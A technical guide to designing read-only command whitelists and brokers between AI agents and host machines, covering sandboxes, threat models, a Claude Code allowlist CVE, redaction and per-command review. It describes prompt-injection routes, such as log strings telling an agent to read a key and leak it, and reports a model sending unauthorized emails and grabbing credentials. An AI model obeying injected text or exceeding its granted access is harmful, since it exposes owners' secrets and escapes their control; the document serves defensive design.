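# Read-only command whitelists between AI agents and the host machine

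## Background: agents, hosts and the broker between them

A read-only command whitelist is a list of operations that an AI agent may ask a real machine to perform, all of which return information and cause no change that the machine's owner has forbidden. Many products call it an "allowlist". A small trusted program on the machine, called the broker, holds the list, carries out the agent's requests that are on it and refuses all others. System administrators have given people limited access to servers in much the same way for decades. An AI agent differs from those users because its next request depends on text it has just read, some of which may come from people the owner does not know.

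### How an agent runs a command

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's computer. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a directory. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model sends a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

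The model acts on the host only through the harness, so the harness is an obvious place to check a command before it runs. Whatever the command prints becomes part of the model's next input.

A *program* is an executable file such as `du`, which adds up the space that files occupy. *Arguments* are the pieces of text a caller passes to a program when starting it. The command `du -s /var/log` has two, `-s` and `/var/log`. An *option* is an argument, usually starting with a hyphen, that changes what the program does. For example, `-s` makes `du` print a single total instead of a line for each subdirectory. An *environment variable* is a named value that a program receives, along with its arguments, from whatever started it. The variable `PATH`, for example, lists the directories in which to look for programs, so changing it can change which program a name refers to.

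A *shell* is a program that reads a line of text, works out which programs and arguments it describes, and starts them. Its own language also lets a line insert a variable's value, feed one command's output into another or send output to a file. A caller can skip the shell and give the operating system the program name and arguments as separate items, called an *argument vector*. The *local shell* documentation page for AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, describes both routes. In AG2's restricted mode, which uses no shell, variables and command substitutions reach the program as literal characters. The two forms are easy to confuse. For example, Codex's shell tool declares its command as an array of items, but the worked example in Bolin's own post passes a single string.

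When the agent and the broker are separate programs, they need a channel to communicate. A *Unix socket* is a connection point that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. It usually has a path like a file, so ordinary file permissions can limit who may connect. A *remote procedure call*, or RPC, is a structured request from one process to another to perform a named operation and return the result. The socket carries the RPC as bytes, in a format that both programs can check.

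### Why a sandboxed agent still needs the host

An agent that can run `curl`, a program for fetching data over a network, can also read cloud credentials, reach the internal network and overwrite files, according to the introduction to the shell from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. Developers therefore put agents in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can read, write and reach. Some sandboxes are remote. The one in Google Cloud's *Shell sandbox quickstart* runs the agent's command in a remote container and returns the output, error messages and exit code (a number that indicates success or failure), and nothing runs on the customer's own infrastructure. This suits untrusted code but doesn't help a customer find out why a server has stopped working.

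Red Hat's documentation chapter *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* lists the same difficulty among its known limitations. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of offering tools to AI programs, and Red Hat's server offers read-only tools for inspecting Linux machines. When the server runs inside a container, it cannot inspect the host. The software is an unsupported Developer Preview, but its sample questions, such as "Which filesystems are running out of space?", give a fair idea of what people want to ask.

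Suppose a web server starts failing with the error "no space left on device", and somebody asks a sandboxed agent to find out why. A disk report run inside a remote sandbox would describe the sandbox's disks, so the model requests a tool that reports free space on the server. The harness passes the request to the broker on the server. The broker finds the operation on its list, checks the parameters, runs `df` (which reports the free space on each filesystem) and returns the table. The table shows that the filesystem holding `/var` is full, with 50 GB in use.

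The harness appends the table to the prompt, and the model requests the sizes of the directories under `/var`. The broker runs `du`, which reports a total of 20 GB, leaving 30 GB unaccounted for. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, deleting a file removes its name, but the space stays occupied as long as some process has the file open. The model therefore requests a list of deleted files that are still open. The broker runs `lsof`, which lists open files, and the output shows that a logging process is holding open a deleted 30 GB log. The model's answer recommends restarting the logging process. The agent cannot do this itself because the whitelist contains no restart operation, so a person reads the answer and decides whether to restart the process.

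The figures are invented, but the method is ordinary, and Datadog, a monitoring company whose system is discussed below, offers agents all three programs. A fixed report prepared in advance would have worked less well, because each request depended on the previous answer. A broker that runs `du` under an account without access to every directory will also return a total that is too small, and the model can distinguish the two causes only if it receives the error messages along with the numbers.

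### Text that gives orders

The loop that makes the diagnosis possible also exposes the model to text written by other people. If the model had requested the last lines of the web server's log, it would have read text from strangers, because servers commonly record the string a browser sends to identify itself, and the visitor can choose that string. A visitor could use it to tell AI agents to fetch a private key and send it somewhere. *Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

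Harnesses label the model's input. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each message in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with system messages given the most and the assistant's own the least. Command output comes back as a separate type of item. But the weight a message actually gets depends on how the model has learned to treat these labels, and no operating system enforces it.

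In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished mechanisms that prevent mistakes from mechanisms that provide protection. They wrote that the first kind are useful, but that those a user can deliberately bypass "have little value in providing protection". A filter that catches an agent's slips is of the first kind. Once the agent reads logs, web pages or other people's source code, somebody may be steering it through that text, so the whitelist has to hold against a person who is trying to get round it.

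### Three places for the boundary

The README of *agent-shell-tools* (2026), a set of tools for coding agents, describes two ways to set the boundary between agent and host.

When the agent is inside the sandbox, its whole process runs in a container built on nsjail, a Linux isolation tool. The agent can run anything there, but it cannot reach the host's credentials or alter the host's files. A separate component, `command_filter`, uses a small rule language to control the few commands that the agent may run on the host. Those commands run with the user's "ambient credentials", the logins and keys that any program gets because that user started it. If a faulty rule allows a command it should have blocked, that command therefore runs with the user's authority. Apart from a network connection, this is the arrangement in the full-disk example, and it gives a broker the most to do.

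The agent can also run on the host and send its commands into a sandbox, where a service executes them and streams the output back over a Unix socket. Those commands need no filter, though `command_filter` may still govern others that run on the host. Developers like having the agent next to their own files and logins, but this arrangement leaves the harness outside the sandbox. *agent-shell-tools* leaves file access to the agent's native file tools, so an agent on the host could open a private key without issuing a command for the filter to examine. AG2 has a similar gap. Before a command runs on the local machine, AG2 checks the paths written in it against a list of forbidden ones, but misses those that a program such as `find` opens on its own.

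Codex's sandbox applies to its own shell tool, but according to Bolin, tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. A broker reached through MCP is one of those tools, so its designer should assume that the harness will add no restrictions.

In a third arrangement, the agent runs in the cloud or elsewhere, and a small program runs on each server. Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* describes one such system. The AI client sends its request to Datadog's backend, which forwards it to a runner that the customer has installed on the server. An interpreter inside the runner executes the request using its own built-in versions of the permitted commands, and the output returns by the same route. Datadog controls the list of permitted commands from its backend and can immediately disable an individual command if it proves unsafe. The customer can narrow the list further in a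 file on the server.

Supplying the command list from Datadog's backend suits an organization with hundreds of machines, which would otherwise have to maintain a list for each. It also requires the owner to trust another company's servers. The risk is limited because Datadog's interpreter contains no command that writes to the filesystem. A bad list from the backend could let the agent read more, which can do plenty of harm, but it could not add a program for deleting files.

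Red Hat's MCP server runs near the agent and logs in to each machine over SSH, the standard protocol for secure remote login, so it needs no new program on those machines. It uses an account without administrator rights, and the account's permissions limit every tool. However, the read-only list is at the agent's end of the connection, and the setup instructions create an SSH key that allows an ordinary login. A process that obtained the key could bypass the list.

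### Older systems of the same kind

SSH has long let an administrator tie a key to one fixed command in the file where a server keeps the keys it accepts. The manual page for OpenBSD's *sshd* gives the example of a key that permits only remote backups. Whatever command the client sends, the server runs the fixed one instead. It saves the client's text in an environment variable, `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`, so the fixed command can be a script that acts as a simple broker, comparing the text with a list and acting only on a match. A forced command alone still lets the client request other services, such as forwarding network connections. The option `restrict` turns those off, along with any others that later versions of the software make it possible to restrict.

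`sudo`, the usual way to let a Unix user run particular commands with another account's authority, works from a file of rules. The manual page Arch Linux's *sudoers* sums up the form of a rule as "who where = (as_whom) what". One of its examples lets a single user, on a machine called boulder, list files, signal processes and remove print jobs under the account `operator`. Three details carry over to brokers for agents:

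- A rule that names a program without arguments permits any arguments, so an administrator who meant to allow one harmless report has allowed every option the program has.
- By default `sudo` starts the command with a fresh, minimal environment, because environment variables can change a program's behavior and no list of dangerous ones is complete.
- The tag `NOEXEC` stops many programs from launching further programs, on systems that support it. The manual's example is a text viewer and an editor, both of which can otherwise open a shell.

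That last problem is the classic weakness of *restricted shells*, which are ordinary shells with some features missing. In the restricted mode of bash, the common Linux shell, a user cannot change directory, alter `PATH`, start a program by giving its full path or send output to a file. But these limits don't apply to the programs the shell starts, so a user can escape them all by running an editor that can open an unrestricted shell.

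The earlier design closest in structure to a broker is *privilege separation* in OpenSSH, the most common implementation of SSH, which adopted the technique in 2002. A login server needs administrator rights for a few steps, but most of its code handles data from strangers on the network. OpenSSH therefore handles that data in a process without special rights. When this process needs something privileged, it asks a small monitor process, which performs only a short list of operations. The design treats the unprivileged process as something an attacker might take over, rather than as malicious in itself, and a designer can reasonably treat an agent that reads untrusted text the same way.

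### The principles behind them

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protected subsystem" for a collection of programs and data that outsiders can use only by calling designated entry points. A broker is a protected subsystem whose entry points are the commands on the whitelist. Their paper also sets out eight design principles for protection, four of which apply most directly to a broker.

*Least privilege* means that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. A broker that reports disk space can give most of its answers without administrator rights, and for the rest it needs them for only part of the work.

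*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system should refuse access unless permission has been given. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which the user complains about, whereas a mistake in one that excludes tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use. This is the basic case for a whitelist over a list of forbidden commands. Agents arguably strengthen it, since an agent may try many variants of a command, including ones its owner never thought to forbid.

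*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. This requires a reliable way to identify where each request came from. It also makes schemes that save time by remembering an earlier decision suspect, because the authority may have changed since. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use does not exercise improper access paths, so people have to find them by reading the code line by line, which is practical only when there is little code.

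Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles served best as warnings, not absolute rules. They saw a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, which the designer should review until it is accounted for or turns out not to matter. The file tools that bypass the filter in *agent-shell-tools* are an example. When the agent runs inside the sandbox, the bypass is accounted for because the tools can reach only what the container exposes. But the filter doesn't restrict these tools if the agent runs on the host, so the owner needs another control for the files that matter.

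## Deciding what the whitelist has to protect

Before choosing any commands, a designer needs to know which files, services and credentials on the host matter and what could happen to each. A list of these risks and what would stop each one is usually called a threat model. For a read-only whitelist, the list can be short. The whitelist protects very well against changes to data but does almost nothing to prevent its disclosure.

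### Four causes and four losses

An *honest mistake* involves no bad intent from anyone. A model asked to free some space might delete a directory it mistakes for a cache. It might also paste a configuration file into a support ticket without noticing that the file contains a password.

An *injected instruction* reaches the model through prompt injection, like the browser string in the web server's log. A warning in the prompt lowers the risk, but Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can phrase the instruction in endless ways, so nobody can be sure the warning will work every time.

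A third cause is a model pursuing something its user did not ask for, with no outsider involved. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic reported that its model Opus 4.6 had in rare instances sent unauthorized emails to complete tasks, and that it had observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. Such a model may still be working on its assigned task, but by means its user would have refused.

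The fourth is *a compromised process in the sandbox*. If the agent installs a software package that contains malicious code, that code runs beside the agent and may be able to connect to the broker's socket directly, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model of anything. The code can send thousands of requests in any form the socket accepts, and the broker may be unable to tell them from the agent's.

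Any of these can lead to changed data (a loss of integrity), disclosed data (a loss of confidentiality), lost service (a loss of availability) or misused credentials. Misused credentials belong in a separate column because a key or password can be used to damage other machines.

The table below shows whether a read-only whitelist prevents each combination, assuming that every operation on the list only reads and that the broker has no bugs. Both conditions take work to achieve.

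| Cause | Changed data | Disclosed data | Lost service | Misused credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes. The list has no operation that writes or deletes. | No. The model can read a password by accident and repeat it in its answer. | Mostly. Nothing on the list stops a service, but a search of the whole disk can slow a busy server. | Mostly. The model has no reason to use a key it comes across, though a listed command may use a stored login. |
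| Injected instruction | Yes. The broker refuses a write whoever suggested it. | No. The attacker chooses the file and tells the model where to send it. | Partly. The attacker can ask for the most expensive reads, again and again. | Partly. The list has no login operation, but the attacker can use a copied key from elsewhere. |
| Model pursuing something else | Yes, through the broker. The model may still look for another route. | No. The model can read whatever seems useful to it. | Partly. A model that keeps retrying can overload the host. | Partly. A token found in a file may work in another of the agent's tools. |
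| Compromised process | Yes. The broker's answer does not depend on the model's behavior. | No. The process can read at machine speed and use any network connection the sandbox has. | Partly. The process can flood the broker with requests. | Partly. The process can send a copied key to a machine the attacker controls. |

The first column gives the reason to have a read-only whitelist. Whether an operation writes doesn't depend on who asked for it or why, so one rule covers all four causes. The rule also still works if the model becomes more capable or the attacker more inventive, as long as the assumption about the list is true.

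Every entry in the second column is a failure, because a rule about what a command does to the machine doesn't limit what its output contains. The command that prints the last lines of a log can also print a private key, and neither use changes the disk. A read-only restriction protects integrity but not confidentiality, which the designer has to protect by other means.

A read-only whitelist only partly protects against lost service, because reading still uses processor time, memory and disk bandwidth. The text search in Datadog's restricted shell uses a pattern engine whose running time grows in proportion to the input, whereas some engines can take exponentially longer on a badly chosen pattern. The shell's `tail` command cannot follow a file indefinitely, and its `ping` cannot flood a target with packets. A broker also needs a time limit for each command and a limit on how many run at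 once.

The last column depends heavily on the second. An agent that reads a deployment key can't use it through the broker, but anyone who receives a copy may be able to change data on every server that accepts the key. The "yes" entries in the first column therefore apply only to changes made through the broker. Occasionally a read exposes a credential without printing it. On Windows, opening a file at a network path can send the user's Windows credentials to the machine named in the path, according to Anthropic's documentation on permissions for its coding agent Claude Code. A listed command may also use a login stored on the host, which is covered in the section on preventing a read-only call from gaining more authority.

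### A list of safe commands that was too broad

Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer. It asks the user to confirm commands before running them, except for those on a list it treats as safe. A flaw in that list entered the public catalog of software vulnerabilities in August 2025 as CVE-2025-55284.

According to *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code versions before 1.0.4 had an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", which let the tool read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's context, the text it works from. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), credits an outside researcher with reporting the flaw. Anthropic later forced all versions before 1.0.24 to update.

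GitHub, which supplied the catalog entry, rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10, or "high", with a high impact on the affected system's confidentiality and none on its integrity or availability. The flaw therefore affects what the table's second column covers, but not what the first covers. The rating describes what an attacker could do, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation as of 18 August 2025 and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-55284*.

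A reviewer who calls a command "safe" because it changes nothing on the machine can approve both halves of the theft, since sending a copy of a file to a stranger leaves the file unchanged. The reviewer also has to ask where the command's input can come from and where its output can go. With Claude Code, a person would have seen the command if the whitelist had not approved it, and might have stopped it. A broker that handles requests unattended has no such person, and the same mistake in its list would apply to every request.

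Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that run without confirmation, including `cat`, which prints a file, and `grep`, which searches for text. Anthropic documents several exceptions. For example, `ps`, which lists processes, needs approval if one of its arguments could make it print environment variables. This exception is meant only to prevent disclosure, since printing a variable doesn't change anything.

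### Three conditions for data theft

The advisory's requirement for untrusted content is one of three conditions that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these conditions prevents an outsider from using the agent to steal data in this way.

A broker meets the first condition almost by definition, though how much it exposes varies. A broker that reports free disk space exposes very little, while one that prints any file its account can open exposes customer records, source code and keys.

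A broker on a company's own server can still meet the second condition, because outsiders' text turns up in many places there. Web logs contain browser strings, and mail logs contain addresses that senders choose. Outsiders may also have written commit messages or named uploaded files, and file names appear even in the output of a command meant to report only their sizes. A designer should assume that any broker useful for diagnosis returns some untrusted text. The agent probably also reads web pages or tickets through its other tools.

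The third condition depends mostly on things outside the broker. Willison considers the possible ways to send data out "almost limitless". Any tool that can make a web request would work, as would a link in the agent's answer if a user clicks on it, because the link's address can contain the stolen text. In the full-disk example, the broker's commands only print to a reply. But if the same agent can also fetch documentation from the web, a visitor could use a string in the log to instruct the model to read a configuration file and request a web address containing the password. This would take only one permitted read by the broker and one page fetch by the web tool.

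The test therefore has to cover the whole agent with all its tools. This is awkward for the broker's developer, especially if the broker is available through MCP, because users can combine it with tools the developer has never heard of. Willison says that vendors who had this problem in their own products usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. A broker's developer often can't do that, but does decide how much private data the broker returns.

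A filter for malicious instructions is a weak substitute for removing a condition. Willison points out that vendors advertise such filters as catching 95% of attacks, which he regards as a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 60 attempts would have a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who can vary the wording and watch the result may well do better.

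The three conditions describe theft by injected instruction, which is only one row of the table. Removing untrusted text from the agent's input would not stop a model from pasting a password into a public ticket by mistake, or a malicious package from querying the broker directly. This is another reason to limit what the broker returns.

### Limiting what a reply can contain

The most useful limit is a list of directories the broker may read. Datadog's shell checks all file access against such a list, which the customer can narrow to, say, the monitoring program's own settings and logs. Anything not listed is unreadable, including directories created later.

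The alternative is to allow reading everywhere except for secrets. Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands takes this approach. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands in the sandbox can by default read nearly the entire computer, including credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name each file and environment variable. This is convenient for a developer whose tools read files from all over the disk, but for a broker it reverses the fail-safe default, because any secret left off the list is exposed.

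Exclusions still help inside a permitted directory. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature of Codex that lets an owner mark each path as readable, writable or denied. A more specific rule overrides a broader one, so a project directory can be readable while its `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, are denied. OpenAI recommends read access to the whole filesystem only when a profile intentionally needs it.

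Such a rule may not work. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to using Codex, warned that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything on a computer regardless of its configuration, despite what the documentation claimed. OpenAI's feature may have improved since then. An owner can test the rule by putting a file with a made-up secret in a forbidden directory and asking the agent for it. The broker has to check whether access is allowed when it opens the file (see the section on building the broker).

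A single directory can also hold both harmless data and secrets. `/var/log` may hold a harmless web log next to an application log that records every customer's session token, and `/etc` mixes network settings with database passwords. A repository's history can still contain a key that somebody deleted from the current files years ago. The owner has to check a directory's contents before listing it.

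#### Processes and services

A reply can expose secrets even if no one opens a file. Programs sometimes take a password as an argument, and on many Linux systems any user can see the arguments of every running process. Environment variables often hold access tokens. Linux normally shows a process's variables only to the account running it and to the administrator, but a broker may run as either. Datadog's version of `ps` never reads arguments or environment variables. Its `lsof` shows "(restricted)" in place of any path outside the permitted directories.

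If a process listing leaves out arguments, it may be impossible to tell apart six Java programs running on the same server. A broker could instead return the name of the service each process belongs to, which is usually what the agent needs to know, without exposing the full command line.

The same secret may be available through another command. A user of systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, had hidden a service's configuration file from other accounts to protect the values in it. A reply in the systemd mailing list thread *Environment-variable security?* explained that any program on the machine could still get the service's environment variables from systemd, and that nobody could reasonably turn this off. The advice was to keep secrets out of environment variables. A broker operation that reports a service's status should therefore return only a few chosen fields, such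 as whether the service is running and when it started.

The broker's environment variables may include its owner's tokens. Datadog's shell starts with an empty environment, so a command that prints variables prints nothing.

#### Ways out of the host

A broker for local diagnosis should have no command that can contact another machine. This rules out programs that fetch web pages, but commands that only test a connection need the same scrutiny. If a command accepts a machine's name, the host usually has to look that name up, and the lookup can send the name, including any text placed in it, to a server run by whoever owns the domain. Datadog permits `ping` while describing its shell as having no network egress (outgoing traffic). A cautious customer can remove `ping` from the list on the server, or a broker can offer an equivalent that tests only a few fixed addresses.

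Attackers may still be able to steal data when network access is limited to approved sites. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can give them a way to do it, because anyone can have an account there. It advises restricting files and network together. An agent under an attacker's control could send out SSH keys if the network were unrestricted, or tamper with the system to regain network access if only the network were restricted. The operating system can block the network for the broker's commands even if the whitelist contains a mistake, as the section on additional checks explains.

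The reply also leaves the host. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that security researcher Elad Meged showed in July 2026 that an approved read, combined with a default of publishing command output, could leak secrets from Anthropic's own automated pipeline. He advises following the agent's output to every later stage and asking whether something there publishes it, loads it as configuration or passes it to a tool with broader access. Copies also remain in the conversation history, in the broker's own log and perhaps with the company that runs the model. An owner who wouldn't email a file to that company shouldn't give the broker access to it.

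For the server with the full disk, these decisions could lead to the following policy:

- The agent may see free space on every filesystem and the sizes of directories under `/var`, but no file contents there except the web server's own log.
- Process listings give the program, its service, its memory use and its start time, without arguments or environment variables.
- The list of deleted files that are still open hides names outside the web server's log directory but keeps their sizes, so the missing 30 GB remains visible.
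- Answers go to the operations team's private channel, and this agent has no web tool.

A visitor's string in the log can still mislead the model. For instance, the model might blame the wrong process, and a person who trusted the answer might then restart something important. But the broker has no private key to pass to the model, and the agent has no obvious way to send one out.

### Why a limit on size is not enough

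Most brokers limit the length of a reply, and it is easy to count this as protection against disclosure. Suppose a broker returns at most 64 KB per reply and accepts at most 500 calls in a session. The agent can then take out

64 KB × 500 = 32,000 KB = 32 MB.

A long private key takes up about 3 KB, so a single reply could hold about twenty copies. To prevent a leak by limiting size alone, the owner would have to cap output for the whole session below 3 KB, roughly the length of a few disk reports. Access tokens are even shorter, and many would fit in a text message.

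Even an operation that returns only "yes" or "no" can reveal a secret. Suppose a search operation reports whether a file contains text matching a pattern, and the file holds a 40-character hexadecimal token. Each character has 16 possible values, and each search can halve the remaining possibilities, so four searches are enough to identify one character. The whole token takes 4 × 40 = 160 searches, well within the limit of 500 calls, and it never appears in the broker's answers.

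Size limits are still worth having. A thief copying a 10 GB customer database at 32 MB a session would need 313 sessions, and someone ought to notice that many. The limits also keep one careless request from filling the model's input with log lines. But they restrict only the volume of data that gets out, and the harm from a stolen key doesn't depend on the key's length.

### Redaction and its limits

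*Redaction* means replacing secrets in the output with a marker before the output leaves. A program can do this by comparing the text with a list of known secrets, or by looking for recognizable patterns, such as the header line of a private key. Comparison can miss secrets that are not on the list, and the program needs access to the secrets it hides. Pattern matching misses ordinary passwords, which look like any other word. It also tends to remove harmless text that the agent may need for a diagnosis, such as long Git commit identifiers.

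GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, redacts stored secrets from its logs. But GitHub's *Secrets* cautions that this "is not guaranteed", because a secret can be transformed in many ways before a job prints it. The service can redact only the secrets that the current job uses. GitHub's *Secrets reference* advises against storing structured data as a secret. According to a rule for Datadog's code-checking tool, when a job parses a secret that holds several values, redaction can miss the result because it differs from the stored secret.

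In those cases the transformation is usually an accident. An agent following an attacker's instructions can transform the text on purpose if the broker offers text-processing commands. Once the agent has replaced each letter with another, or printed only every second character, the output no longer matches a known secret or a known form. Redacting the final output is therefore weakest against the callers that matter most. It works much better against honest mistakes, such as printing a configuration file that has a password on line 40, and those are common enough to justify it.

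A stronger method keeps the secret away from the command. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code's sandbox can *mask* a credential, so that a command reading the environment variable gets a placeholder. If the command then makes a web request to an approved site, a program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value before the request reaches the site. Rearranging the placeholder cannot reveal the secret, because the command never had it. A read-only broker can use a simpler version of this method by returning a configuration file with its password fields blank and offering no other way to read the file.

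Masking part of a file still depends on finding the secret in it. In Claude Code, the owner can supply a pattern that marks the secret part. If the pattern matches nothing, the default setting on Linux skips the mask, and commands can read the real file. Anthropic recommends a stricter setting, which blocks the file instead, when the pattern might miss a secret. A broker should likewise return an error when it can't find the field it is supposed to hide.

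Since any of these measures can miss something, it also helps to limit what someone could do with a leaked secret. GitHub recommends giving each credential the fewest permissions possible and using service accounts instead of personal ones, preferably with short-lived tokens. An owner can start with the credentials stored nearest to the directories on the list. If the web server's configuration must contain a database password, that password can belong to an account that can read only the tables the website needs and accepts connections only from that server.

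## Deciding whether a command only reads

A read-only whitelist prevents changes only if every command on it just reads, and a program's name is not enough to tell. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small harness whose shell tool runs 13 "read-only commands" without asking for approval, including `git branch`. Git keeps the history of a project's code, and a branch is a named line of work within that history. `git branch` lists the existing branches when run on its own, but it creates a branch if a name follows it, and other options rename or delete one.

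The published description of the tool puts no limit on the arguments. This probably did no harm, because the study was about other parts of the harness and the agents worked in containers. But on a server where a script deploys whatever a particular branch points to, the same whitelist entry could let an agent change what gets deployed.

### What a reviewer has to judge

Whether a command is read-only depends on the exact form the whitelist allows and on which changes the owner's policy forbids. The policy matters because hardly any command leaves a machine unchanged. Reading a file can update its last-access time, and `git status` may update the file Git uses to track the working directory. Most owners will tolerate both changes, but they should do so deliberately, because a process needs write permission to save even a harmless file.

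The "exact form" consists of the program, the subcommand, the options and the target. Many permission systems check only the first parts of that list. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes how one of them, OpenCode, handles a user's choice to "always allow" a command. OpenCode has a table of about 130 entries giving the number of words that identify a command, such as two for `git` and three for `npm run`. Always allowing one `git commit` therefore allows `git commit *`, with any arguments. That is much narrower than allowing all of Git, but under the same rule, a user who always allowed `git branch` to list branches would also have allowed it to delete them.

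A broker has to judge options separately for each program. In `sort`, `--output` names a file to write, according to the manual page *sort(1)*. In `df`, it only selects which columns to print. A broker that refused `--output` everywhere would block useful disk reports from `df`, while one that allowed it everywhere would let `sort` overwrite files.

The target matters even for a program with no dangerous options. `cat`, for example, has no option to write a file, but its target can be a named pipe. A named pipe looks like a file and carries data between programs. Reading from it removes the data, so the program waiting for that data never receives it.

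### Six questions, in order

The reviewer should write down the exact form, open the manual for the installed version, and assume that somebody hostile will choose every part the form leaves open. A trial run is no substitute, because it shows only what one form did on one occasion. The questions are:

1. *Can it write or delete a file?* Temporary files count. When its input is too large for memory, `sort` puts temporary files in `/tmp` even if nobody asked for an output file.
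2. *Can it start another program?* Some options take a command to run. Some programs also start a pager (which shows long output a screen at a time), an editor or a helper without being told to.
3. *Can it open a network connection?* The request may contain no address at all, for instance if the directory it names is on a file server.
4. *Can it change a remote service?* A command can leave the local disk alone and still shut down a machine in the cloud.
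5. *Can it change how something behaves later?* Saved settings and caches can affect a different program weeks afterwards.
6. *Can it use up the machine?* A costly read can slow other work, and some commands never finish.

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If the caller can choose which program to start, the reviewer can stop at the second question, because that program might do any of the things the later questions cover.

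Even if the answer is "yes", the broker can sometimes admit a restricted form of the command that excludes the troublesome option, or replace the command with an operation of its own. If the reviewer can't determine the answer, the command should stay off the list. Evaneos' *agent-callable* (2026), a filter that approves harmless commands so that Claude Code users see fewer prompts, follows this rule because a wiped production database is much worse than an unnecessary prompt.

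AG2 applies only the first two questions to its built-in read-only list. According to AG2's *Sandbox Shell Tool*, the list contains `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `ls`, `grep`, `wc`, `diff`, `stat` and a few other commands, none of which has an option to write a file or run a program. It leaves out `find`, `file` and `git` because each can do one or the other through its arguments or, in Git's case, a settings file. The harness that Fan and colleagues built admits `file` and five Git subcommands as read-only, which makes its list less safe than AG2's, though one has to read the commands' manuals to see why.

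### What the manuals show

`find` searches directories for files that match conditions such as name, size or age. According to the manual page *find(1)*, it can also delete what it finds, and it has four actions that run another command and four that write the results to a file. The writing actions create the output file even if nothing matches. The simplest of them, `-fprint`, also empties the file if it already exists, so a search with no results can erase its contents.

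The filter in agent-callable lets an owner forbid those nine actions by name, but it matches names exactly, so forbidding `-exec` leaves `-execdir` available unless the owner lists that too. Abbreviations are harder to block, and Git accepts any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) presents a design for confining a coding agent that an attacker has taken over. Its broker refuses 14 Git options because they write files, run programs or select another repository, and it also refuses any argument that could be the beginning of a forbidden option.

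Listing the permitted options and refusing the rest is simpler. The whitelist then rejects abbreviated options, options added in later versions, and anything else the reviewer never considered.

`awk`, which extracts and rearranges columns of text, is harder to classify because its main argument is a program in a full programming language. *FailureMem* (2026), a research system for repairing software, lists "awk in read-only mode" among the read-only operations of its sandboxed shell, along with `find` and `sort`. Standard `awk` has no such mode, and the closest thing is the `--sandbox` option in GNU's version. According to GNU's *Command-Line Options*, this option disables the function that runs other programs, input and output redirection, and loadable extensions. But the same page describes other options that write a list of variables, a tidied copy of the program or a performance profile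 to a file, and it doesn't list these among the things `--sandbox` disables. Without `--sandbox`, a GNU `awk` program can also connect to another machine through a special file name, as GNU's *Using gawk for Network Programming* explains.

A broker can usually avoid deciding whether commands such as `awk` and `sort` only read. The agent can already run them in its own sandbox, so the broker only has to return the text. If the input is too large to send, such as a 5 GB log, the broker needs its own search operation.

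`journalctl` prints entries from the log that systemd keeps. phpMan's *journalctl(1)* includes an example that deletes entries older than two days, so a program that seems only to read can erase evidence an investigator needs. According to Red Hat Plumbers' *journalctl*, it sends its output through the pager `less` by default. `less` can open a shell, so the broker should turn the pager off explicitly.

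The output of `journalctl` also depends on which user runs it. According to *journalctl(1)*, it shows only the entries that user may see, so a broker running under an ordinary account may return a partial log that looks complete. Members of the `systemd-journal`, `adm` and `wheel` groups can read all entries. The broker's account should be in `systemd-journal`, because `wheel` members can often perform administrative tasks and `adm` traditionally carries extra privileges.

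The table applies the six questions to ten common commands. "Restrict" means the broker accepts only the form in the second column. "Replace" means the agent gets the same information another way.

| Command | Form that only reads | What changes that | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `df` (free space) | A report on local filesystems with fixed options | One option makes the system write out pending data first. Naming a path can cause the system to mount a disk there, and a dead network disk can make the command hang. | Admit with fixed options |
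| `cat` (print a file) | One regular file in a permitted directory | No option writes, but the target may be a pipe or a device. | Restrict the target |
| `tail` (print the end of a file) | A limited number of lines from one regular file | The follow options keep the command running. | Restrict |
| `sort` (put lines in order) | Sorted text returned in the reply | Options name an output file, a compression program to run or a directory for temporary files. | Replace: the agent sorts in its sandbox |
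| `find` (search for files) | Tests on name, size and age, with results printed | Nine actions delete files, run commands or write results to a file. | Replace with a search operation |
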